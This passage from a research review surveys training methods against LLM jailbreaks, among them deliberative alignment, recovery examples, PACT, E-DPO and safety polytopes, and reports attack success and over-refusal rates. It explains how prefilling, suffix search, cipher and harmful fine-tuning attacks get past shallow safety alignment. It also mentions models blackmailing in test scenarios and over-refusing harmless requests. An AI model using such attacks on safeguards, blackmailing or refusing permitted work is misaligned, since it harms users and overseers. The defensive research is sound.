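The mix of training examples also had a large effect. The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless prompt in the test set because its data contained too few cases where a refusal ranked low. In training with rule-based rewards, changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal.

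### Teaching a model to reason from the policy

In both methods so far, the policy shapes the training signal and then drops out of sight. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to put the policy's content into the model. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
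2. They insert the relevant policy text into the system prompt and collect the model's reasoning and answers to safety-related requests.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts but keep the reasoning, which refers to it, and discard weak examples.
4. They fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without a reminder.
5. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

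In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, matches it to a rule about facilitating crime, and refuses. Such reasoning is a plausible remedy for mismatched generalization, because a model that first works out what a request means can apply a rule it learned from plain requests.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while answering more harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in much more than deliberative alignment, so the comparison does not show how much that method contributed.

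*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) later compared open models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answer about 41,000 harmful requests with the relevant policy provided. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned five smaller reasoning models on 1,000 of the examples with perfect scores.

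The average attack success rate (ASR) across the five models fell from 45.0% to 9.7% on 250 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Llama Guard judged one answer to each prompt, at temperature zero. The smallest fall was on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 46.8% to 15.2%. The unpaired 95% interval for that fall is about 24 to 39 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests dropped by only about one point on average.

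Over-refusal was a larger drawback. On XSTest, two of the trained models answered only 68.9% of harmless prompts on average. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1%, while the share of safe answers across the safety benchmarks fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the larger pool of 41,000 requests to train six "student" models on reasoning written by seven "teacher" models. The students picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. In these answers, their token probabilities stayed closer to those of their original versions, which suggests that training had hidden the old behaviour without removing it. Bigger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, but a 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on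 general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half of the time. They lowered ASR by a further 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, by choosing the answer whose internal state least resembled the original model's. This reduction comes from selecting answers rather than from the training. The variability in answers also helps an attacker who can resend a prompt, and tests with a single answer at temperature zero cannot reveal it.

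Fixed prompts also don't test a model against an attacker who adapts. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models using guidelines the models had written themselves, then tested them without the guidelines in the prompt. Against an attack that searched for effective templates on each model separately, supervised fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a 14-billion-parameter model by 26 points, while DPO lowered it by only three. Training also made the models refuse more harmless prompts, mainly those built to look like jailbreaks.

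### Constitutional text in midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers continue training a model on selected text. In 2026, several groups used it to introduce written principles before the model learned to behave as an assistant.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a model spec, a written account of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents described. This midtraining also reduced agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative while carrying out a task.

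Desiree Cho and colleagues at Oxford built a similar dataset from Anthropic's constitution. They compared the resulting models with a control after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after further training on unrelated tasks. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, the constitutional models did better on several measures, including safety questions unlike those in training, and were less prone to blackmail in experimental scenarios. The summary does not include a jailbreak success rate.

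Some of the advantages faded when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives apply this kind of pressure. Better answers to safety questions are therefore a poor predictor of how well these models would resist attacks.

Documents about good behaviour may also need accompanying examples. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing its traits and then on conversations that displayed them. They credit the conversations with making the traits robust in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic researchers had the impression that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. They measured misaligned behaviour in situations designed to tempt the model, which again differs from measuring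 whether it refuses a user who is trying to jailbreak it.

### Rules or refusal data?

Most rule-based methods give a model many new examples of refusing harmful requests. Any reduction in jailbreak success may therefore come from training on these refusals, with the rules serving only as a convenient way to write them. Zhang's experiment and the main test of STAR-1 cannot rule this out, because both compare a model that received rule-based safety data with one that received no such data.

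Studies that vary the number of rules give the sceptic some support. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of revised answers, though they expected it to make the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles, produced an effective constitution with only 15 of its original 58 principles. In *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models repeatedly on their own reasoning about safety rules, removing the general rules barely changed resistance to jailbreaks but increased over-refusal. Those rules seem to have helped the model recognise when it didn't need to refuse, a benefit that ASR doesn't measure.

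Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They removed the reasoning about policy from their 1,000 training examples and kept the same requests and final answers. These are the resulting ASRs on WildJailbreak:

| Model | Before training | Reasoning and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8% | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | 12.4% | 33.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.8% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
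| Qwen-1.5B-Instruct | 39.6% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 42.8% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 26.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% |

In the first three models, which already reasoned before answering, the policy reasoning lowered ASR by a further 10 to 22 points. In the other three, which normally answer directly, it made the training less effective, although the difference for the smallest could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning format disrupts what these models had already learned about safety. Llama's 0.4% with plain refusals may reflect a tendency to refuse too much, since the training used 1,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones.

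This test does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the reasoning either. The reasoning models may have done worse because answers without reasoning did not fit their usual format, and DeepSeek-R1 was given the policy when it wrote every answer, including those in the "answers only" version. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to compare the full examples with equally long safety reasoning that refers to no policy. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) suggests that format matters. Its guidelines tell the model how to reason, for example by reflecting on its answer, and each added guideline lowered the ASR of LLaMA-3-8B. A version trained to reflect could rate an answer's safety at zero and still give harmful help, until the last guideline required the final response to follow from the rating.

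There is better evidence that adding rules to refusal data improves safety. When Mu and colleagues kept the refusals in supervised fine-tuning but removed the rule-based reward from reinforcement learning, safety improved moderately, but less than with the reward. The model trained with the reward had more safety training as well as more exposure to the rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues held the fine-tuning data fixed while changing the spec, but they measured values and agentic behaviour instead of jailbreaks.

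Copying refusals cannot fully explain why training on written rules makes models more resistant to jailbreaks. The best evidence comes from *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), which trained small add-on modules on advice and stories based on Anthropic's constitution, without any harmful requests. These modules improved defence against jailbreaks, whereas modules trained on similar material from a handbook without values weakened it. However, the advice and stories showed characters acting on the constitution, so the gain may have come from good examples as much as from the rules behind them.

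## Restricting which tokens, internal states or answers may change

Every token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so safety training can prevent most harmful answers by changing only how answers begin. Qi and colleagues found that current training changes little else, and they called this shallow safety alignment. Researchers have since tried to make training affect later tokens, to protect the opening tokens from later changes, and to restrict internal states or whole answers.

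### Evidence that safety training is shallow

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 plain harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which has had no safety training, start its answers with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that a text which opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help. Safety training can get most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

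To see whether it does so, the researchers used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They fed these answers to a chat model and its base model and compared the two models' predictions at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to v as the next token, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave one of them 95% while the base model gave it 5%, D would be about 2.65. For both Llama and Gemma, D was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

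In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, which anyone with the weights can do, and therefore gets past much of the safety training. The attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 42.1% of the time with five tokens of a harmful answer filled in and 57.0% with 40. Suffix searches exploit the same weakness, since they usually look for a string that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing to the request. Repeated sampling can produce such an opening by chance.

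Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example answers do not start with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that a reward model could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. It suggests that this tendency also leaves models vulnerable to attacks other than those on the opening tokens.

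Training does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence for many-turn conversations in which the model assesses the user's intent before deciding whether to answer, and the changes from training are spread over the whole assessment. But as Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence shows only that a model differs from its base version, not that it is safer. Its safety has to be tested with attacks.

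### Learning to refuse after a bad start

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)

Shallow training makes the first factor tiny and can leave the second close to 1. Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second with "safety recovery examples", which pair a harmful request with an answer that starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such examples. The refusal came first half of the time and followed 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text the other half. Only the refusal counted towards the training loss, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. The training also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, which kept it from changing in other ways.

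Success rates fell for all three kinds of attack. The rate for prefilling with 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the rate for varying the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. After the extra training, the suffix search was the most effective of the three, at 18.4% on HEx-PHI (down from 36.5%) and 19.0% on AdvBench (down from 65.6%). Scores on general tests barely changed. However, the drops in attack success are measured against the model before the extra training, so they include any effect that training on 256 more ordinary refusals would have had.

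*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which introduced decoupled refusal training, provides a better-matched comparison. It first confirmed the bias towards early refusals. Under six attacks, only two of Llama 3 8B Instruct's 480 refusals began after the fifth token. The paper then trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In a second version, it put a harmful opening of random length before each safe answer, much as in the recovery examples.

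In a third version, they added a term to the training loss that rewards the word "sorry" at every position in a harmful answer:

−Σ ln P("sorry" | request, harmful answer up to this point)

A harmful answer of 300 tokens thus gives the model 300 lessons in stopping, where a recovery example gives one. The researchers judged the responses themselves, with these results:

| Attack | Ordinary refusals | With harmful openings | With "sorry" at every position | With both |
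|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise as a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Rewriting by another model | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| Hand-written templates | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Cipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Removal of the chat format | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Automated prompt search | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone substantially reduced the success of the last three attacks but had no effect on the first two. A request hidden in a coding task may not look harmful until the model is well into its answer, and training the model to stop at only one point per example apparently did not prepare it for that. The full method lowered the average success rate over the six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%. On a larger Mistral model, the individual results average 77.1% before and 12.6% after, although the paper's text gives 79.1%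 and 8.7%.

The training also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered it to 18.0%, with an average ASR of 13.2%, still a large fall from 70.6%. But the over-refusal test used the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the 200 training examples, so the model might still refuse other kinds of harmless requests more often.

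### Limits on later fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can undo its safety training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, six steps were enough to raise its rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the opening tokens. The researchers therefore designed a loss that slows learning on a token as its probability rises above the original model's. For each token the loss is

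(2 ÷ β) × ln[1 + exp(β × Δ)]

where Δ is the log of the token's probability under the original chat model minus the log of its current probability. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies each update by

2 ÷ (1 + r^β)

where r is the current probability divided by the original one. At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the token learns at the normal speed. Once the probability has grown tenfold, the multiplier is 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The opening is then nearly frozen, and the remainder of the answer can adapt to the customer's task.

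After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests with the limit and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Performance on ordinary tasks was usually within two points of normal fine-tuning, though Llama lost about four points on a mathematics test.

These reductions are measured against a model that an attacker has already damaged. Llama started at 1.5% and ended at 4.6%, so the limit preserved most of its refusals and added none. The test requests were also plain. The attack was the harmful training data, which an ordinary user typing a jailbreak into a chat window does not control.

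The same reservation applies to PACT, a more recent method. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose tokens by identity instead of position. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safe answers to harmful requests and looked for tokens to which it gave much higher probability than its base model did. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. When they raised the base model's scores for the top 50 tokens, harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This shows that the tokens matter for refusals, but raising their scores would be a poor defence, because a model pushed towards "I cannot" at every step would presumably refuse harmless requests too.

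During later fine-tuning, PACT penalizes the model if its probabilities for these 50 tokens drift from the original model's, with larger weights for the tokens that differed most. When a training example contains a harmful answer, having that answer in its input makes the original model less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes the original model's probabilities with those it produces when the user's request is left out.

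In the main tests, a tenth of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave harmful answers to 7.0% of plain HarmBench requests. This rose to between 94.5% and 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to between 13.5% and 29.5% with PACT, depending on the customer's task. Wang, Shi and colleagues also retested Qi and colleagues' limit on the opening tokens, which did less well than in the original experiment. On the mathematics task, the HarmBench rate with this limit was 80.0%, and task accuracy was 26 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The retest used other models, more harmful data and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, any of which could explain the weaker result.

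The choice of tokens seems to matter less than the title suggests. In an experiment that added PACT's components one by one, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and then weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Finally, mixing in the predictions made without the request lowered it to 10.5%.

It is doubtful that PACT can do more than preserve refusals. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, the model trained with PACT gave harmful answers to three of StrongREJECT's 313 requests (0.96%), compared with five (1.60%) for the starting model. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 9.5% to zero after fine-tuning, but Qwen and Gemma became less safe. None of these tests used disguised requests.

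### Matching the answer to the plain request

Consistency training aims to make a model answer a disguised request the same way it answers the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to four Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

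Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on answers. The model answers the plain request, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the disguised one. The alternative, activation consistency training (ACT), works on internal states. It minimises the average of

(internal state on the disguised request − original internal state on the plain request)²

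over all layers, and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Matching the states at every token position had made training unstable. ACT never shows the model an answer at all.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned on answers from an older model and tried DPO with the answer to the plain request as the preferred answer. The first two columns below give the ASR on two sets of jailbreaks, and the other two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered.

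| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

The reductions in jailbreak success from BCT are far too large to be due to the choice of prompts. The over-refusal figures are less precise because they rest on only 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, but the 25-point drop on WildJailbreak is clear. Developers normally add examples of harmless requests to limit over-refusal, which Irpan and colleagues did not do. They note that other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

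Most of the protection from BCT seems to come from training on jailbreaks paired with refusals, whoever wrote the refusals. Because the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request, BCT amounts to fine-tuning on refusals of disguised requests. Training on the older model's answers has nearly the same effect without requiring the model to match its own behaviour. Compared with BCT, the older answers left Gemini with a somewhat higher ASR and less over-refusal. On Gemma 3 4B the pattern was reversed. The older answers cut the ClearHarm rate from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT cut it only to 33.7% but kept more of the harmless answers. Using the model's own answers also keeps the training data from going out of date when developers change their policy.

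ACT lowered jailbreak success on all five models, usually by less than BCT, and often with no loss of helpfulness on harmless requests. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. Combining ACT and BCT on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

These results call for caution because the test jailbreaks included some types used in training, and the reported rates combine these with unfamiliar ones. Also, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the judge, including for its own fine-tuned versions. The researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on harmful requests, chosen to be difficult, and agreed with 91% of them.

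### A safer reference model

Staying close to a reference model is a problem if that model gives harmful answers. *Mission Impossible* argues this formally. Under its assumptions, preference training can make a harmful answer unlikely but never impossible, and an attacker who can shift the model's probabilities far enough can probably elicit it. The proof does not show how hard such a shift is in practice.

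The proposed remedy, E-DPO, changes what the model has to stay close to. Let x be a harmful prompt, x′ the same prompt with an added instruction to follow ethical standards, A the preferred answer and B the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(β × ln[P(A | x) ÷ P_ref(A | x′)] − β × ln[P(B | x) ÷ P_ref(B | x′)])

Ordinary DPO has x in all four places. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to a refusal and a harmful answer after the plain prompt, but makes the refusal nine times as likely as the harmful answer after the safety instruction. To reach the same loss, the model in training then needs a ratio of refusal to harmful-answer probability nine times as high as under ordinary DPO. It is not given the instruction, so it has to behave cautiously without it.

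The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which *Breaking Jailbreaks*, a news summary of the work, identifies as one already fine-tuned with Constitutional AI. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the harmful prompts in a public preference dataset. These are the average success rates over plain requests and ten kinds of attack:

| Requests | Before preference training | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
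| HarmBench | 44.47% | 42.00% | 36.95% |
| AdvBench | 40.09% | 28.40% | 20.89% |

Since DPO and E-DPO used the same data and the same starting model, the differences of 5.1 and 7.5 points are fair estimates of the safer reference's effect. Few other methods of this kind have such a clean comparison. The gain varied by attack. On AdvBench, the success rate of one automated token search fell from 39% to 15%, while that of persuasive rewording stayed at 4%. On HarmBench, the strongest attack still succeeded 51% of the time. A different training seed could also produce average differences this large, so the result needs repeating with several seeds. General quality fell slightly, with MT-Bench scores of 6.8 for DPO and 6.6 for E-DPO.

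### Boundaries around internal states

Other researchers focus on the model's internal workings. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that refusals depend on a small fraction of a model's neurons and that a single direction in its internal states can control them. It calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) proposes preserving information about the user's intent in the model's internal states throughout the answer, so that a harmful opening does not erase it.

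Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, draw an explicit boundary. They convert the model's internal state into a list of numbers f and learn a set of linear limits from examples labelled safe or unsafe:

φ₁ · f ≤ ξ₁, φ₂ · f ≤ ξ₂, and so on

Each limit cuts the space of possible states in two, and the states that satisfy every limit form a many-sided region called a polytope. While the model answers, a program checks each state against the limits. If a state falls outside the region, the program looks for a nearby state inside it and continues from there. For example, if the only limit is that the first number may not exceed 2, the program would move the state (5, 1) to (2, 1).

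The researchers trained the limits on examples from the three most effective attacks for each model and tested nine attacks in all. The average ASR fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2 1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change noticeably. Under many attacks, however, Ministral's steered answers were incoherent, which may account for some of its lower ASR. A version that refused whenever a state fell outside the polytope cut Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%. This suggests that many ordinary exam questions produced states outside the polytope, and that the model still answered them correctly when steered.

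Training here changes only the limits on the language model's internal states, not the model itself. Without the program that corrects those states, the model is exactly as easy to jailbreak as before. The results show that many harmful answers pass through recognisable internal states, but they are not evidence about constraint-based training of the model itself.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

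Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) does change the weights, but its constraint protects something other than safety. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to make a model safer without harming its mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. If the columns of K are the inputs that arise during general tasks, a change Δ to the weights has no effect on those tasks as long as ΔK = 0, because then

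(W + Δ)K = WK

If the third number in every such input were zero, for example, training could change the third column of W freely. Real inputs rarely follow such a simple pattern, so the researchers recorded them for 1,000 general examples, found the directions in which they had almost no strength, and kept only the part of each safety update that lay in those directions.

The updates themselves came from reinforcement learning with rewards from Llama Guard 4. On HarmBench requests, harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On SORRY-Bench, where there was more room to improve, they fell from 34.2% to 16.8% and from 41.9% to 19.5%. Most general scores changed by less than a point. (Safe RLHF, which the researchers ran as a baseline, raised Llama's HarmBench rate to 41.3%, so training with a harm limit can make an already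 cautious model less safe.)

Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning either without any constraint or with the usual penalty on drift from the reference model. Without a constraint, the models became safe but lost general ability. The drift penalty preserved their ability but gave up much of the safety. NSPO kept most of the safety and most of the ability. The constraint therefore reduces harmful answers only indirectly, by allowing developers to drop a penalty that limits the reduction.

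The evidence on jailbreaks is limited because the tests were mainly plain harmful requests, and both models already refused most of them. The general tests covered mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, so they would not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### The methods side by side

The table below shows drops in jailbreak success in percentage points. The last column shows over-refusal, or another drawback if the researchers didn't measure over-refusal.

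| Method | What it restricts | Models | Attacks | Absolute fall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Continuation of a harmful opening | Llama 2 7B Chat | Prefilling, suffix search, varied sampling | 18 to 83 | General scores down by at most 2.3 points |
| Decoupled refusal training | Every token of a harmful answer | Llama 3 70B | Six, including ciphers and coding disguises | 62 on average | Over-refusal up 45 points, or about level after extra training |
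| BCT | Answers to disguised requests | Gemma 2 and 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two sets of jailbreaks | 22 to 68 | 0 to 25 points fewer harmless requests answered |
| ACT | Internal states on disguised requests | Same as BCT | Same as BCT | 8 to 58 | From 8 points fewer harmless requests answered to 3 more |
| E-DPO | Drift from a safely prompted reference | Mistral 7B | Ten kinds, and plain requests | 5 and 8 on average, against DPO | MT-Bench down 0.2 |
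| Safety polytope (no change to weights) | Internal states while answering | Llama 2 7B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2 1.5B | Nine | 13 to 53 on average | Some incoherent answers |
| NSPO | Weight changes that affect general tasks | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Mainly plain requests | 1 to 22 | Most general scores within 1 point |
| Limit on opening tokens | Drift in later fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | Harmful fine-tuning data | 71 to 84, against ordinary fine-tuning | Task scores down by up to 4 points |
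| PACT | Drift of 50 tokens in later fine-tuning | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | Harmful fine-tuning data | 65 to 87 on HarmBench, against ordinary fine-tuning | Task scores down by up to 3 points |

The size of the fall is a poor basis for ranking the methods. PACT has some of the largest falls because ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data had first pushed the rates as high as 95%. Llama 2's rate started at 12.9%, so the polytope could not have lowered it by more than that. E-DPO's small falls reflect only one change to the loss, while BCT's large ones include the whole effect of training on about a thousand refusals. The studies also used different judges, including human readers, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama Guard.

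Two groups trained models on harmful openings followed by refusals, and their differing results show how much these choices matter. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, these examples lowered every attack success rate by at least 18 percentage points. In the experiments on decoupled refusal training, they lowered the average success rate of the four black-box attacks by only about 8 points, from 63.6% to 55.8%, compared with a model trained on the same requests with ordinary refusals.

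## Whether the effect holds across models

Recovery examples lowered jailbreak success on Llama 2 7B Chat, and E-DPO lowered it on one Mistral model. It is hard to judge from a study of one model whether the same training would work on another, because models with identical safety training can still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

### 150 models with the same safety training

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues tested 150 small models made from 75 base models. Three base models were pretrained on each of 25 mixtures of text, or "data recipes", and those three differed only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Chang and colleagues sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared how often the models failed to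 refuse them.

If the same prompts break two models, their failure rates across prompts will be highly correlated. But a rate based on 20 responses is noisy, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The researchers estimated the noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and corrected for it:

corrected correlation = r ÷ √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates. Without noise, both reliabilities would be 1. For a typical pair of models from one pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985. The last column below gives the share of prompts that broke the other model at least nine times in ten, among those that broke the first that often.

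| What the two models share | Average correlation | Near-certain jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked far more than reordering the safety examples. Also changing the pretraining data made little further difference. The three averages ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

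Fixing the pretraining seed does not remove the variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the three resulting models had an average correlation of only 0.844. The two repeats used the same hardware and software, but their correlation was still only 0.851. Small, unpredictable differences in how the processors carry out the calculations seem to be enough to give a model different weaknesses.

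The most effective attack also changed between models. Of 91 hand-written templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that were copies of the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes are noise, but both figures come from the same prompts.

### What a fall on one checkpoint can show

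With WildGuard, the main judge, the pretraining data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the base model within its recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. With a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, the base model accounted for the largest share, at 49%, and the recipe for only 23%.

In percentage points, the standard deviation was 2.7 between base models of one recipe and 2.1 between copies of one base model. A study that trains B base models P times each therefore estimates the recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of

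√(2.7² ÷ B + 2.1² ÷ (B × P))

Training one base model once gives an error of 3.4 points. Training it four times lowers the error only to 2.9, while training three base models once each lowers it to 2.0. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore add base models before adding repeats.

A drop in failure rate can be measured more precisely between two copies of the same base model, because they share a pretraining run. If that run shifts both failure rates equally, its effect cancels, leaving only the variation from each copy's safety training, which has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The difference between the copies then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points, and a 95% margin of about 6 points. With two different base models from the same recipe, the margin would be between 9 and 10 points. By this rough guide, E-DPO's 5.1-point advantage over DPO on HarmBench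 could be chance variation from the training order, but its 7.5-point advantage on AdvBench probably is not. The guide comes from one kind of safety training on small models, and other methods may vary more.

The choice of attack can also produce a drop in jailbreak success that the training didn't cause. If researchers pick the template that works best on the copy without the constraint and test only that template on both copies, it will tend to do worse on the second regardless of the training, because part of its lead on the first was probably luck. Large sets of prompts are less prone to this error. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke each model most often, using separate responses to choose and to score them. These prompts broke another copy of the same run 99.4% as often, and a model from a different run on the same data 93.1% as often. Jailbreaks collected against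 one model will therefore look about 7% weaker on another, even if the two had identical safety training.

### The same change of safety data on nine base models

The safety data stayed the same in all of these comparisons. Chang and colleagues also replaced the 110,800 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with an equal number from other public collections, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts and the rest of the training the same. They tested this replacement on nine base models from three recipes.

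For the main recipe, jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data, compared with 0.811 between models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data therefore had more effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating pretraining did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Almost all of the gap between the two correlations came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection. When the safety data differed, the correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on HarmBench's hand-written templates. This may be because the original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not.

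The new data also lowered the average failure rate, which the researchers had expected to rise. The rate fell from 49% to 25% on the main recipe and from about 52% to 36% and 38% on the other two. Because the drops ranged from 14 to 24 points, the drop on one recipe would have been a poor estimate for another.

The true falls may be smaller, because the judge missed many refusals. Human labels for some responses from the main recipe's models give the judge's precision and true positive rate, which allow a correction:

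true failure rate = judged failure rate × precision ÷ true positive rate

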